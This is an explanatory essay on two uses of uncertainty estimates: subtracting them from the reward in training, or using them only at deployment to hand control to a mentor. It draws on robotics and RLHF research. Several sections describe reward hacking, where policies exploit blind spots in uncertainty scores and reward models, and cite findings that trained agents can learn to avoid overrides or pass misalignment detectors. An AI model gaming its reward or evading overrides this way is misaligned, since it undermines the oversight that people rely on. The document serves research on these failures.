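# Uncertainty as a training penalty versus uncertainty as a deployment-only trigger for handing over control

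## What are the two ways to use an uncertainty estimate?

An uncertainty estimate is a number that indicates how little a learning agent's training has prepared it for a given situation and action. Designers can use it in two ways. They can subtract it from the reward during training, so that the agent learns to avoid situations in which it is unsure. Or they can leave training unchanged and use the estimate only after deployment, handing control to a person or another trusted controller whenever it is high. Both uses can rely on the same estimate, but only the first gives the agent a chance to adapt to it during training.

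### The agent and its training

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a situation s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a), a number for how good the step was by the designers' standards. The policy, written π, is the learned rule that chooses the agent's actions. Training adjusts the policy over many attempts to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an attempt. Most methods give later rewards somewhat less weight. Deployment begins when the designers put the trained policy to use, and in the simplest case the policy doesn't change after that.

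Much of the work on uncertainty concerns agents that learn without interacting with the real environment. Engineers record a fixed dataset, fit a model that predicts what follows each action, and train the policy using that model as a simulator. The model tends to be accurate where the data are dense and can be badly wrong elsewhere. Policy training doesn't reveal these errors, because it treats the model's predictions as real outcomes.

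Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data engineers collect. For example, a robot may be unable to predict whether a lift will be busy at noon even with records of a thousand noons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For a robot policy, *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) describes epistemic uncertainty as how poorly the training data support a situation.

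An uncertainty estimator, u, is a learned function that gives each situation and action an uncertainty score. One common method is to train an ensemble, which is several copies of a model started from different random points, and use the disagreement among their predictions as the score. Another is to measure how far the current situation is from those in the training data.

Either score is a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and can fail to track it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that in two idealised training regimes, the spread of an ensemble depends on the training procedure and not on epistemic uncertainty.

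### The penalty and the gate

An uncertainty penalty replaces the reward during training with

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

where the weight λ sets how much reward a unit of uncertainty costs. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, gave the standard method of this kind. The choice of λ matters a good deal. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained walking policies for a four-legged robot inside a learned model. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies exploited the model's errors and then collided with things or failed to walk when tested outside it. With λ at 2 or above, the robot often just stood there. A weight of 1 worked.

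A gate leaves the reward as it is and operates on the action:

executed action = the policy's action, if u ≤ τ

executed action = the mentor's action, if u > τ

Here u is the score of the action that the policy proposes, and τ is a threshold. When u exceeds τ, the gate fires and control passes to the mentor. This is called a handoff. The mentor need not be a person. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) allows for human operators or trusted AI policies. In *ReDAct* (2026), a method for language-model agents, a larger model chooses the action when a smaller one is uncertain. Other papers call the mentor an "expert" or "supervisor."

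A gate is deployment-only if the uncertainty score plays no part in training the policy. *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) presents a pure example, HULA, although HULA's score is not purely epistemic.

The threshold sets how much of the mentor's time the gate uses. *ENCP* (2026) reports an experiment on a simulated agent that follows written instructions to navigate. The uncertainty score was the number of possible moves that a statistical procedure could not rule out. On its own, the agent succeeded in 71.2% of episodes. When it asked for help whenever more than 15 moves remained, it succeeded in 76.9% and asked on 6.4% of steps. A threshold of 8 raised success to 91.1%, but the agent asked for help on nearly a third of steps. The mentor was the simulator, which has access to the goal and makes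 no mistakes, so a human mentor would probably do less well.

### One robot and one corridor

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. It earns 10 points for a delivery and loses one for every minute on the way. The route it knows takes six minutes, for a return of 4. A newly opened corridor would cut the trip to three minutes, for a return of 7, if the learned model is right about the corridor. But the training data hold almost nothing from there. Say that the uncertainty score is 0.1 for each minute on the known route and 2.2 for each minute in the corridor. (All these numbers are invented.)

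Under a penalty with λ = 1, the known route is worth 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 and the corridor 7 − 6.6 = 0.4, so training produces a policy that takes the longer, known route. If λ were below 0.5, the robot would learn to take the corridor instead. After training, the robot doesn't need an estimator on board. It takes the long route every day, whether or not the corridor is safe, and doesn't signal to anyone that it is avoiding the corridor. If building work one day closes the known route, the robot may enter the corridor with no mechanism for anyone to take over.

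Under a deployment-only gate, training uses the plain reward, and the policy learns to favor the corridor by 7 to 4. On the first morning the robot turns towards the corridor, the uncertainty score is 2.2, above the threshold of 1, so the gate fires. A remote operator drives the robot through and gives back control on the far side. The same thing happens the next morning because the policy hasn't changed. Each delivery takes three minutes of an operator's time, and the building needs an operator available to respond.

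The penalty trains the robot to avoid situations with a high uncertainty score, so if training succeeds, the robot rarely enters them. The gate changes only who acts, not what the robot learns, so the robot may still go directly into those situations. Its safety then depends on the gate triggering and on the mentor being able to handle the situation.

### Blind spots

Both arrangements assume that the score is high where the agent's predictions are bad. Suppose instead that the corridor looks like every other corridor in the building, but that the cleaners have just waxed the floor. The score stays at 0.1, and the robot's predictions about how it will brake are wrong. This is a blind spot: a situation where the uncertainty score is low although the agent's predictions are wrong. The penalty costs next to nothing there and the gate does not fire. (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and Shah (2018), in *Discovering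 Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, used the phrase in a related sense, for errors that an agent cannot foresee because its features do not let it tell different situations apart.)

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested a case similar to the waxed floor. In their simulation, a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a surface, and an ensemble of three learned models predicts what will happen next. When they made the surface slippery mid-run, the error in the block's predicted position grew to 2.79 times its normal size, while disagreement among the models fell to 0.77 of its normal level. An alarm tuned to go off in 5% of ordinary runs went off in 2% of the slippery ones. A change of lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. All three models based their predictions on the motion of the robot's arm and not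 on how the block responded, so a change in that response did not make their predictions diverge. For this reason, Khan and Šiljak do not expect a more varied ensemble to help.

The architecture can impose a similar limit. In the four-legged robot's model, the five ensemble members share a large part of one network. Singh (2026) points out in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* that they can disagree only about information that the shared part carries.

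Scores based on distance from the training data can also miss faults. Keller and colleagues tested one on a simulated robot arm whose reported hand position was off by three centimetres, and it separated the faulty cases from the sound ones no better than chance. A second score, based only on the robot's reported state, separated them perfectly. Mild noise in the camera images caused the reverse error, raising some scores with no observed drop in success. This kind of error is less serious than missing a fault, which can lead to an accident, because it only loses the agent some reward or takes some of the mentor's time.

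How often an agent ends up in its blind spots depends partly on luck and partly on whether anything is steering it there. The usual name for the second possibility is Goodhart's law, a maxim from economic policy that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) tie the severity of this effect to the gap between the measure and the goal behind it. They construct an example of over-optimisation in which very large gaps are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. An uncertainty score that is mostly sound but has a few severe blind spots seems similar, though the comparison is informal.

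### Four places where a score can enter

Using an uncertainty estimate in the reward and using it at deployment are the two ends of a range of selection pressure. Selection pressure is the degree to which a process favours policies because they get a good score.

When the uncertainty score is a penalty in the reward, training directly favors any policy change that lowers the score, other things equal. It does so equally whether the change leads the policy to situations where uncertainty is actually low or to ones where the estimator wrongly gives a low score.

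Designers can also use the score to trigger handoffs during training without penalising them. In the robot's case, the operator would take over in the corridor during practice runs too, with no points deducted. An override occurs when the environment replaces the action the policy proposed with another. The reward formula stays the same, but the policy's return now depends on when the gate fires, so training can adapt the policy to the gate. Whether it does depends on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that some common algorithms produce policies that ignore overrides, while others produce policies that actively avoid overrides that lower their reward.

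Designers can also use the score after training, to choose among finished models. A company might train ten delivery policies on the plain reward and ship the one that triggers the fewest handoffs in a trial. This still selects on the score, but more coarsely than training on it would, because the company can only pick from the policies that training produced. MacDermott (2025), in *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, gives a numerical example that concerns a test for misaligned models (models with aims their designers did not intend) rather than uncertainty. In the example, one training idea in ten yields an aligned model. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a model's weights is enough to fool it. If the designers penalise failure during training, MacDermott guesses that a model which passes still has only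 about a 10% chance of being aligned, because training will have taught the misaligned ones to pass. If they save the test for the end and discard whatever fails, these assumptions give a 50% chance, since nine aligned and nine misaligned models pass out of every hundred. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that an ordinary training objective already contains many partial measures of alignment, and that some measures do more good in training than when held back for a final test.

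If the uncertainty score is used only at deployment, it doesn't affect which policy training produces. The policy may still run into the score's blind spots, and may do so often if the plain reward happens to lead there, but no part of the process has favoured it for having a low score.

Real systems mix these arrangements, and a rule's form doesn't reliably show which one it belongs to. MOReL, an offline training method, compares uncertainty with a hard threshold, as a gate would, but does so during training. As Khan and Šiljak describe it, crossing the threshold ends the simulated run in a penalty state. Ebtekar and Cohen combine a cautious objective with a handoff. Their agent treats a very large loss as possible even though the real environment never inflicts one, so it rates unfamiliar plans poorly, and a mentor takes over when the value it predicts for its own best plan falls to a fixed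 level. Keller and colleagues tried one kind of score in two roles. It picked out cases to refer to a stronger policy, and in a separate experiment it selected the demonstrations on which the robot would train next, which shaped the policy without changing the reward.

A training penalty saves the mentor's time but trains the policy against the uncertainty estimate. A deployment-only gate keeps the estimate out of training, but a mentor must be available and the policy never learns to avoid trouble. Which use makes the estimate less reliable, and what must we give up to prevent that?

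## What does a policy do to an uncertainty penalty it is trained on?

Training with an uncertainty penalty adjusts the policy to increase

J(π) = E[total reward] − λ E[total uncertainty score]

where E is the average over the situations and actions that the policy itself brings about. Most algorithms work by trial. The policy attempts the task many times inside the learned model, and the algorithm makes an action more likely if a high penalised return followed it and less likely if a low one did. The estimator usually stays fixed throughout, so nothing the policy does can make the score more accurate. The policy can only change where it goes and what it does there.

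Let e(s,a) be the model's real error for an action in a situation, in the same units as the score u. The penalty then splits in two:

−λu = −λe + λ(e − u)

The term −λe penalizes the policy for relying on the model where it is wrong, as the designers intend. The term λ(e − u) rewards the policy in proportion to how far the score u understates the error e. Only the sum of the two enters the return, so a change that leads to situations well covered by the data and one that leads to a blind spot gain equally if they lower u by the same amount. The predicted reward then decides between them, but the model's predictions are wrong in the blind spot. When those errors raise the predicted reward, training keeps the change that leads there.

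A policy ends up in a blind spot only if one exists within reach and training leads the policy to it. If that happens, nothing in J pushes the policy back out.

### Raising the weight

An obvious response is to raise λ. Take the delivery robot again, with the known route (return 4, total score 0.6) and the waxed corridor (predicted return 7, total score 0.3), where in reality the robot would slide into a wall. A robot that stays parked earns nothing and, let us say, has a score of zero. The penalised returns are:

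| λ | Known route | Waxed corridor | Staying parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 10 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 | −14 | −2 | 0 |

No value of λ makes the robot take the known route, because the corridor is worth 3 + 0.3λ more and a heavier penalty widens the gap. When λ is above about 6.7, the known route is worth less than staying parked. Above about 23, the corridor is too, so the robot stops delivering. Even familiar ground carries a small uncertainty score, and a policy that does nothing incurs the least. When λ is very large, the task reward hardly matters and training optimises the uncertainty score alone, much as when developers reward a language model only for its own confidence.

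A larger λ helps when the score is too low by the same proportion everywhere. If u is always half the real error, doubling λ corrects the penalty. For MOPO, Yu and colleagues advise raising the weight if the score underestimates the error and lowering it if the score overestimates the error. But one multiplier can't correct a score that is about right in most places and far too low in a few.

### MOPO's guarantee

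The proof behind MOPO shows exactly where the problem lies. Yu and colleagues set out to make the penalised return a lower bound on the real one. For a policy π, η(π) is the expected return in the real environment, η̂(π) is the expected return in the learned model with the plain reward, and η̃(π) is the expected return in the learned model with the penalised reward. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

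The proof begins with the difference between η̂ and η. At each step in the learned model, the predicted next situation may be better or worse than the one that would really follow, measured by the return the policy would go on to collect from there in the real environment. Yu and colleagues show that η̂(π) − η(π) is exactly γ times the discounted sum of these one-step differences along the policy's path in the learned model.

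We can't compute the one-step differences without knowing the real environment, but we can bound them. Let d(s,a) be the distance between the model's prediction and the truth. One suitable distance, which lies between 0 and 1, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. With this distance and rewards between 0 and 1, each one-step difference is at most c times d(s,a), where c = 1/(1 − γ).

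Then comes the assumption on which everything rests:

d(s,a) ≤ u(s,a) for every situation s and every action a

Under this assumption, and with λ = γc, the penalty at each step is at least as large as the harm that the model's error can do. So η̃(π) ≤ η(π) for every policy. MOPO chooses the policy π̂ with the highest penalised return, and Yu and colleagues prove that

η(π̂) ≥ sup over π of { η(π) − 2λε(π) }

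Here ε(π) is the discounted total of u that a policy π collects in the learned model, and "sup" means the highest value that any policy gives. The trained policy π̂ therefore has a real return at least as high as any other policy's real return minus twice that policy's penalty. The model should be accurate along the paths of the policy that recorded the data, so that policy's penalty should be small, and π̂ should do about as well or better. The same holds for a better policy that strays only a little from the data.

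The proof is one line. For any comparison policy π,

η(π̂) ≥ η̃(π̂) ≥ η̃(π) = η̂(π) − λε(π) ≥ η(π) − 2λε(π)

Suppose that u is too low at a few points. The inequality η̃(π̂) ≥ η̃(π) still holds, because π̂ is by definition the policy with the highest penalised return. The last inequality concerns only the comparison policy, and it holds if that policy stays where the score is sound. But η(π̂) ≥ η̃(π̂) can fail if π̂ visits the points where u is too low. Training makes such visits more likely because it selects π̂ for its high η̃, and a policy can get a high η̃ by visiting points where u is too low and the model predicts high reward.

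A small extension of the proof shows how much blind spots weaken the guarantee. Let B be the discounted total, along π̂'s path in the learned model, of the amounts by which u falls short of d. If the comparison policy avoids the blind spots, the guarantee drops by λB. Take γ = 0.99, so that no policy can earn more than 100 and λ is 99. Suppose π̂ spends a tenth of its discounted time at points where the score is too low by 0.1. Then B = 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, and the guarantee drops by 99 out of a possible 100. This is a worst case, so the policy may still do well, but the theorem no longer gives any reason to expect it. B can be large even if the blind spots make up a tiny share of all situations, because it counts them by how much time π̂ spends there.

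The working version of MOPO doesn't satisfy the assumption. Its uncertainty score is the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts for the next step, and Yu and colleagues say this score "lacks theoretical guarantees". For most of the benchmark tasks, they chose λ by trying values of 1 and 5 and reporting the best final performance. Measuring that performance requires access to the real environment or a simulator, so a team with only recordings would have to choose λ some other way.

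MOPO has a second safeguard, separate from the penalty. Every practice run starts from a recorded situation and, on the benchmark, lasts one or five steps. This probably keeps many policies from getting far enough to exploit a distant error.

### Where the penalty succeeds

Despite the missing guarantee, the penalty often works very well. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, and changed the task from running to jumping while running. The best recorded run scored 1,809 on the new task, while MOPO averaged 4,017. The same method without the penalty averaged −981 and varied enormously between training runs. They also took recordings of a simulated four-legged "ant" running straight ahead and changed the task to running at a 30-degree angle. MOPO scored 2,531, compared with 19 without the penalty and 2,312 for the best recorded run.

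The MOPO experiments also tested the effect of blind spots. Because the half-cheetah is simulated, the experimenters could replace the uncertainty score with the model's true error, which has no blind spots. On the jumping task this gave a return of 3,819, no better than with the ordinary score. On a set of mixed recordings from the standard running task, it gave 6,984 against 6,406, though the ordinary penalty had made no difference to the average return on that set. So blind spots reduced MOPO's return by little or nothing in one case and perhaps a tenth in the other. The experimenters had already found a good λ for these tasks. When the ant had to run at 60 degrees, further from anything in the data, the return fell to 841, less than half that of the best recording.

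The range of weights that work well can be narrow. For the four-legged robot of Li and colleagues, it spanned less than a factor of four, between 0.5 and 2. At lower weights, the reward in the learned model still climbed to high values during training, and the failures showed only in a test outside that model. The uncertainty score may not have been at fault, since Li and colleagues found that it rose together with the model's real error as predictions ran further ahead. At low weights, the penalty was too small to outweigh the false rewards.

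With the penalty's weight set properly, Li and colleagues trained a walking policy on about an hour of recordings from the physical robot and ran it on the hardware. They believe this is the first walking policy learned entirely from recorded data through a learned model and then deployed. The recordings came from an expert policy and included no falls or collisions, so the model only had to be accurate in a narrow region, and the penalty kept the policy inside it. In simulated walking tasks with the four-legged robot and a humanoid, training without the penalty led to collisions and falls.

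None of this required a mentor. Avoiding unfamiliar ground in advance can matter a great deal for a robot in mid-stride, because no remote operator could take over fast enough to prevent a fall.

### Following the slope of the score

Some methods differentiate the learned model and the uncertainty score to calculate which small change to a plan would lower the score fastest, rather than finding it by trial and error. The fine shape of the score then matters, even where there are no data.

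Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023) show in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* that an optimiser using gradient descent to reduce ensemble disagreement can get stuck far from any data. Between and beyond the data points, the members' predictions sometimes cross by chance. Disagreement drops at each crossing, so the optimiser can settle there even though the predictions may be badly wrong. Suh and colleagues give one-dimensional examples with an ensemble of two, and note that small ensembles are especially prone to this problem.

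They found signs of the same effect in a larger problem, planning 60 steps of motion for a cart so that a pole on it swings upright. With ensemble disagreement as the penalty, a gradient-based method produced worse plans than a method that samples many plans and keeps the best, though the sampling method was much slower. They interpret this as evidence of local minima, which random sampling can escape. The penalty itself appears to steer the optimiser towards worse plans. This experiment optimised a plan rather than a policy, but the penalised objective has the same form.

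Their remedy is to use a smoothed distance to the nearest data point as the score instead. They prove that if the smoothing shrinks step by step, minimising this score almost always leads to an actual data point. They also bound the model's error at any point by its error at the nearest data point plus a term that grows with the distance. The bound depends on how sharply the error can change from point to point, which engineers seldom know but can try to estimate from the data. The new score removes accidental dips, but it doesn't help with the waxed corridor, which is close to the data by every measurement the robot makes and where the error changes abruptly.

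### Penalised reward models

The same question arises for language models, where the evidence is more mixed. A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the answer as the action. Developers usually have no formula for a good answer, so they ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which one people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The uncertainty here is about the reward rather than what happens next.

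If training goes on long enough, the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers levels off and then falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. The usual defence is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's answer probabilities move away from those of the starting model. This limits how far the policy can move in any direction, whether or not the reward model is reliable there.

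Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, added an uncertainty penalty. They trained five reward models and gave each answer the reward

mean of the five scores − λ × variance of the five scores

They compared this with the plain mean and with the lowest of the five scores. A much larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and in some experiments they mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among human raters. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers by the penalised score, they saw no overoptimisation, whereas the plain mean did lead to it under mislabelling. When they trained the language model on the penalised score, overoptimisation shrank but didn't disappear. Adding a small KL penalty prevented it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which lowered quality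 considerably.

The members of such an ensemble often resemble each other too closely because they start from the same pretrained network. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. LoRA adapts a large network with little compute by training small additional matrices and leaving the rest unchanged. The researchers trained five sets of these matrices on one network, with an extra term in the training objective that pushed the sets apart, and subtracted the standard deviation of the five scores from the reward.

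In Zhai and colleagues' summarisation experiment, training on the ensemble's mean reward still led to clear overoptimisation, even with the more varied members. Adding the uncertainty penalty eliminated it, and the gold score rose while the ensemble's own score fell. This is good evidence that the penalty worked, since the lost reward apparently came from the ensemble's errors. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty can also discourage good answers that differ slightly from the training data.

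The gold model in that experiment had also labelled the training pairs, so its labels were correct by definition. Any flaw that the gold model rewards, such as a tendency to write long summaries, would not show up as overoptimisation.

A later test gives a less tidy picture. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a language model against several kinds of reward model and had another model compare its answers with those of GPT-4o. They recorded the highest win rate and the training step at which it occurred, after which quality declined:

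| Reward | Best win rate | Step of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Single standard reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensemble mean minus variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| Lowest score in the ensemble | 50.3% | 896 |
| Sun and colleagues' penalised model | 54.7% | 960 |

The penalties delayed the decline but did not prevent it. The ensemble with the variance penalty peaked later than a single reward model, but no higher. Sun and colleagues' own model did better on both counts, but like the four-legged robot, it was sensitive to the penalty's weight. A weight of 10 worked, a weight of 0 gave roughly the same result as the standard reward model, and a weight of 50 stopped the policy from learning anything stable.

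The ensemble may have performed poorly partly because of how its uncertainty was scored. Sun and colleagues tested their reward models on material unlike the training data, including mathematics, legal questions and text in Chinese and Japanese. The ensemble's spread was about the same on all of this material as on ordinary chat, but their own score rose. Their score treats each answer's reward as a range of possible values and measures how much that range overlaps with the ranges of other answers.

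The formula for that score also leaves a gap. An answer whose predicted reward is far above all the others overlaps with hardly any of them, so it counts as certain. A policy could in principle lower the penalty by finding answers that the reward model greatly overrates. The policy in the experiment evidently didn't do this to a ruinous extent before step 960.

### Errors that all members share

An ensemble's spread can only reveal errors on which its members differ. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked for errors that the members share. To get varied members, they pretrained five networks from scratch with different random seeds. In a test of picking the best of many summaries, those picked by an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, against 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and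 85.3% for a single reward model.

About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data contained a list. After training on the ensemble, roughly half of the language model's answers did. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passages they copied from the original. A model trained for factual accuracy instead wrote short summaries with few numbers, which left less to get wrong. In each case, every member of the ensemble rewarded the change.

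Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to the kind of uncertainty that ensembles capture well. Members disagree about close calls between a better and a worse answer, but far from the training data they may all extrapolate in the same direction, and training moves the policy's answers there. These results come from ensembles that averaged their members' scores without penalizing disagreement, so they show that training on the reward led policies into shared errors, but not that this happens with a penalty. Still, a penalty on spread would have had little effect where the members agreed, and in the picking tests, subtracting the standard deviation gave results close to those of the mean.

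Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this limit applies to any analysis of the scores. Each member's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus that member's error. Adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting the same amount from every member's error leaves all the scores, and therefore the disagreement between members, unchanged. So it is impossible to determine from the scores alone whether people really do prefer lists or every member overrates them.

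Their analysis also shows why adding members helps less than one would hope. Split each error into a part c that all J members share and a part v that is independent for each member. Then

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(v)/J

expected disagreement = Var(v) × (J − 1)/J

Adding ensemble members shrinks only the independent part of the error, and disagreement between members doesn't include the shared part, c. In one audit of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. If the average correlation behind that figure stayed the same, an unlimited number of members would be equivalent to about 1.8. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the audit measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all the members.

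They also tried several ways to combine five members when picking the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The uncertainty-penalised rule picked a correct answer 10.8% of the time and the plain mean 10.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The test was weak because the model that wrote the answers got only 3% right.

Other formulas in the same family have the same problem. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mean, the lowest score and the variance penalty are all limiting cases or approximations of one expression, −β log E[exp(−R/β)], where R is the uncertain reward, E averages over its possible values and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If every member gives an answer the same wrong score, R has only one possible value, and the expression equals that score for any β.

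*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known result that, under a KL penalty with weight β, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. The paper shows that the harm from a flawed reward can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the error. It also proves that averaging many reward models removes the harm if their errors are unbiased, but that reward hacking persists if the models share errors.

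Another invented example applies that formula to a penalised reward, with β = 0.5 and three answers that are equally good and equally likely at the start. The ensemble rates answer A correctly, with an uncertainty score of 0.5. It overrates answers B and C by 1 each, but its members agree on B, which scores 0, and disagree on C, which scores 2. Without a penalty, B and C each become about 7 times as likely as A. With λ = 1, C falls to about a third as likely as A, which is the success that Coste, Zhai and their colleagues observed. But B rises to 20 times as likely as A, and to 55 times with λ = 2, because the penalty lowers A's reward but not B's.

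Finding answers like B requires information from outside the ensemble. For mathematics, an exact check of the result is enough. For open-ended writing, the natural candidate is another judge, and Afrin and Shihab tested how well two such judges from different model families agree. The correlation between their rankings was 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that one judge ranked high tended to rank low with the other.

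## What happens when a language model is rewarded for its own confidence?

A penalised reward combines an uncertainty score with a task reward, so each can limit the other's effect on the policy. In 2025 several research groups removed the task reward and trained language models to give answers they were confident in, without using any information about whether the answers were right. Because the uncertainty score is the whole reward, these experiments are the clearest test of how reliable such a score remains when it is optimised directly.

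The test is also harder than the one for an ensemble penalty, because the uncertainty score changes during training. The score is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so a language model can lower it by finding answers it is more confident in, or just by becoming more confident in the answer it already gives.

### Two measures of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At position t it gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability pₜ(v). The token-level entropy at that position is

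H(pₜ) = − Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. The reward is the negative of the average entropy over an answer of T tokens:

reward = −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities are from the uniform distribution U, which gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/V:

self-certainty = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ), where KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/V) Σᵥ log(V pₜ(v))

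With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the two measures look like this at a single position:

| Probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |

Neither measure captures only epistemic uncertainty. If a sentence could equally well begin with "So" or "Thus", the entropy at that word is high even when the model can do the mathematics well.

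### The gains of 2025

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, introduced RENT, which uses negative token-level entropy as its only reward. They trained six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Every model's score rose on all five benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500, AMC and AIME (competition mathematics), and GPQA (PhD-level science questions).

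They also compared several rewards on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was Intuitor, a method from the same period that rewards self-certainty. Another, TTRL, samples several answers to each question and rewards those that match the most common one. The averages cover all five benchmarks:

| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 76.2% | 11.0% | 50.2% |
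| Random, by coin flip | 77.4% | 15.6% | 52.8% |
| Correct answer format only | 77.4% | 15.6% | 52.8% |
| Intuitor | 78.3% | 20.0% | 55.5% |
| TTRL | 82.2% | 17.2% | 55.9% |
| RENT | 82.3% | 27.0% | 57.7% |

A random reward produced about a third of RENT's average gain, and so did a reward for putting the answer in the required format. The rest seems to come from rewarding confidence. The jump on AIME is the most striking, but that benchmark has only 30 problems, so the model solved only about five more.

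Except on GSM8K, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained each model on the same problems they tested it on, without the answers. This design is reasonable for their goal of adapting a model to a particular set of questions. On GSM8K, which has separate test problems, the gains were much smaller. Mistral improved by 11 points, but the other five models improved by about one point or less, and for three of the six, the format reward alone did better than RENT.

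### The rise and the fall

In March 2026, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, reported what happens when such training goes on for longer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tried five rewards, tuning each one separately:

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
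| Majority vote | Matching the most common of several sampled answers | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of the chosen tokens' probabilities | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy | Repetitive text |

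On three sets of competition problems, training on the majority vote at first did as well as ordinary training on the correct answers, or better. As training continued, the model's answers increasingly agreed with one another, so the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

The other failures follow from the formulas. A product of probabilities shrinks with every token. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and a hundred give about 0.00003. The policy can therefore raise its reward by writing less. He and colleagues suggest that an average log-probability would probably remove this bias. But the trajectory-level reward in the same experiment is that average, and training with it led the policy to write longer, repetitive text. Once a model starts repeating a phrase, the next token is easy to predict. If an answer of 100 tokens has an average entropy of 0.5, adding 900 repeated tokens with an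 entropy of 0.01 lowers the average to 0.06 without improving the answer.

He and colleagues then varied the sampling temperature (how random the model's choices are), the batch size, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of answers sampled per question. Nearly every setting ended in decline, though the timing varied. When they combined all the settings that had made training more stable, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

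The starting model made a larger difference. With the majority-vote reward, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on worked reasoning, didn't collapse during the run, and its rewards agreed with the correct answers more than 80% of the time throughout. He et al. call collapse inevitable, which goes a little beyond this result, although a longer run might also have ended in collapse.

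A gate that used the same score would fail on a collapsed model. If the gate called the mentor whenever the model's sampled answers disagreed, it would hardly ever call, because the model's wrong answers agree with each other.

### Why confidence rewards sharpen

He and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem about the majority vote. Let p be the probability that the model gives its majority answer to a question. The reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the ideal update from the current policy is

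new p = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each full update multiplies the majority answer's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose β = 1 and the model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. After one full update, the figures are 64% and 18%, and after three they are 93% and 3%. A real training step moves the probabilities in the same direction, but not as far.

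The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. The policy then converges to giving that answer every time. Strictly, this also requires that the updates not shrink so fast that the answer's probability levels off below 1. He et al. call this amplification of the model's existing preferences "sharpening". They extend the analysis to the other confidence rewards by writing them all in terms of cross-entropy, a measure of how poorly one distribution predicts another.

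Sharpening explains why accuracy rises at first. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on half of the problems, but a single sampled answer is right only a third of the time. If the model always gave its most common answer, its accuracy would rise from a third to a half.

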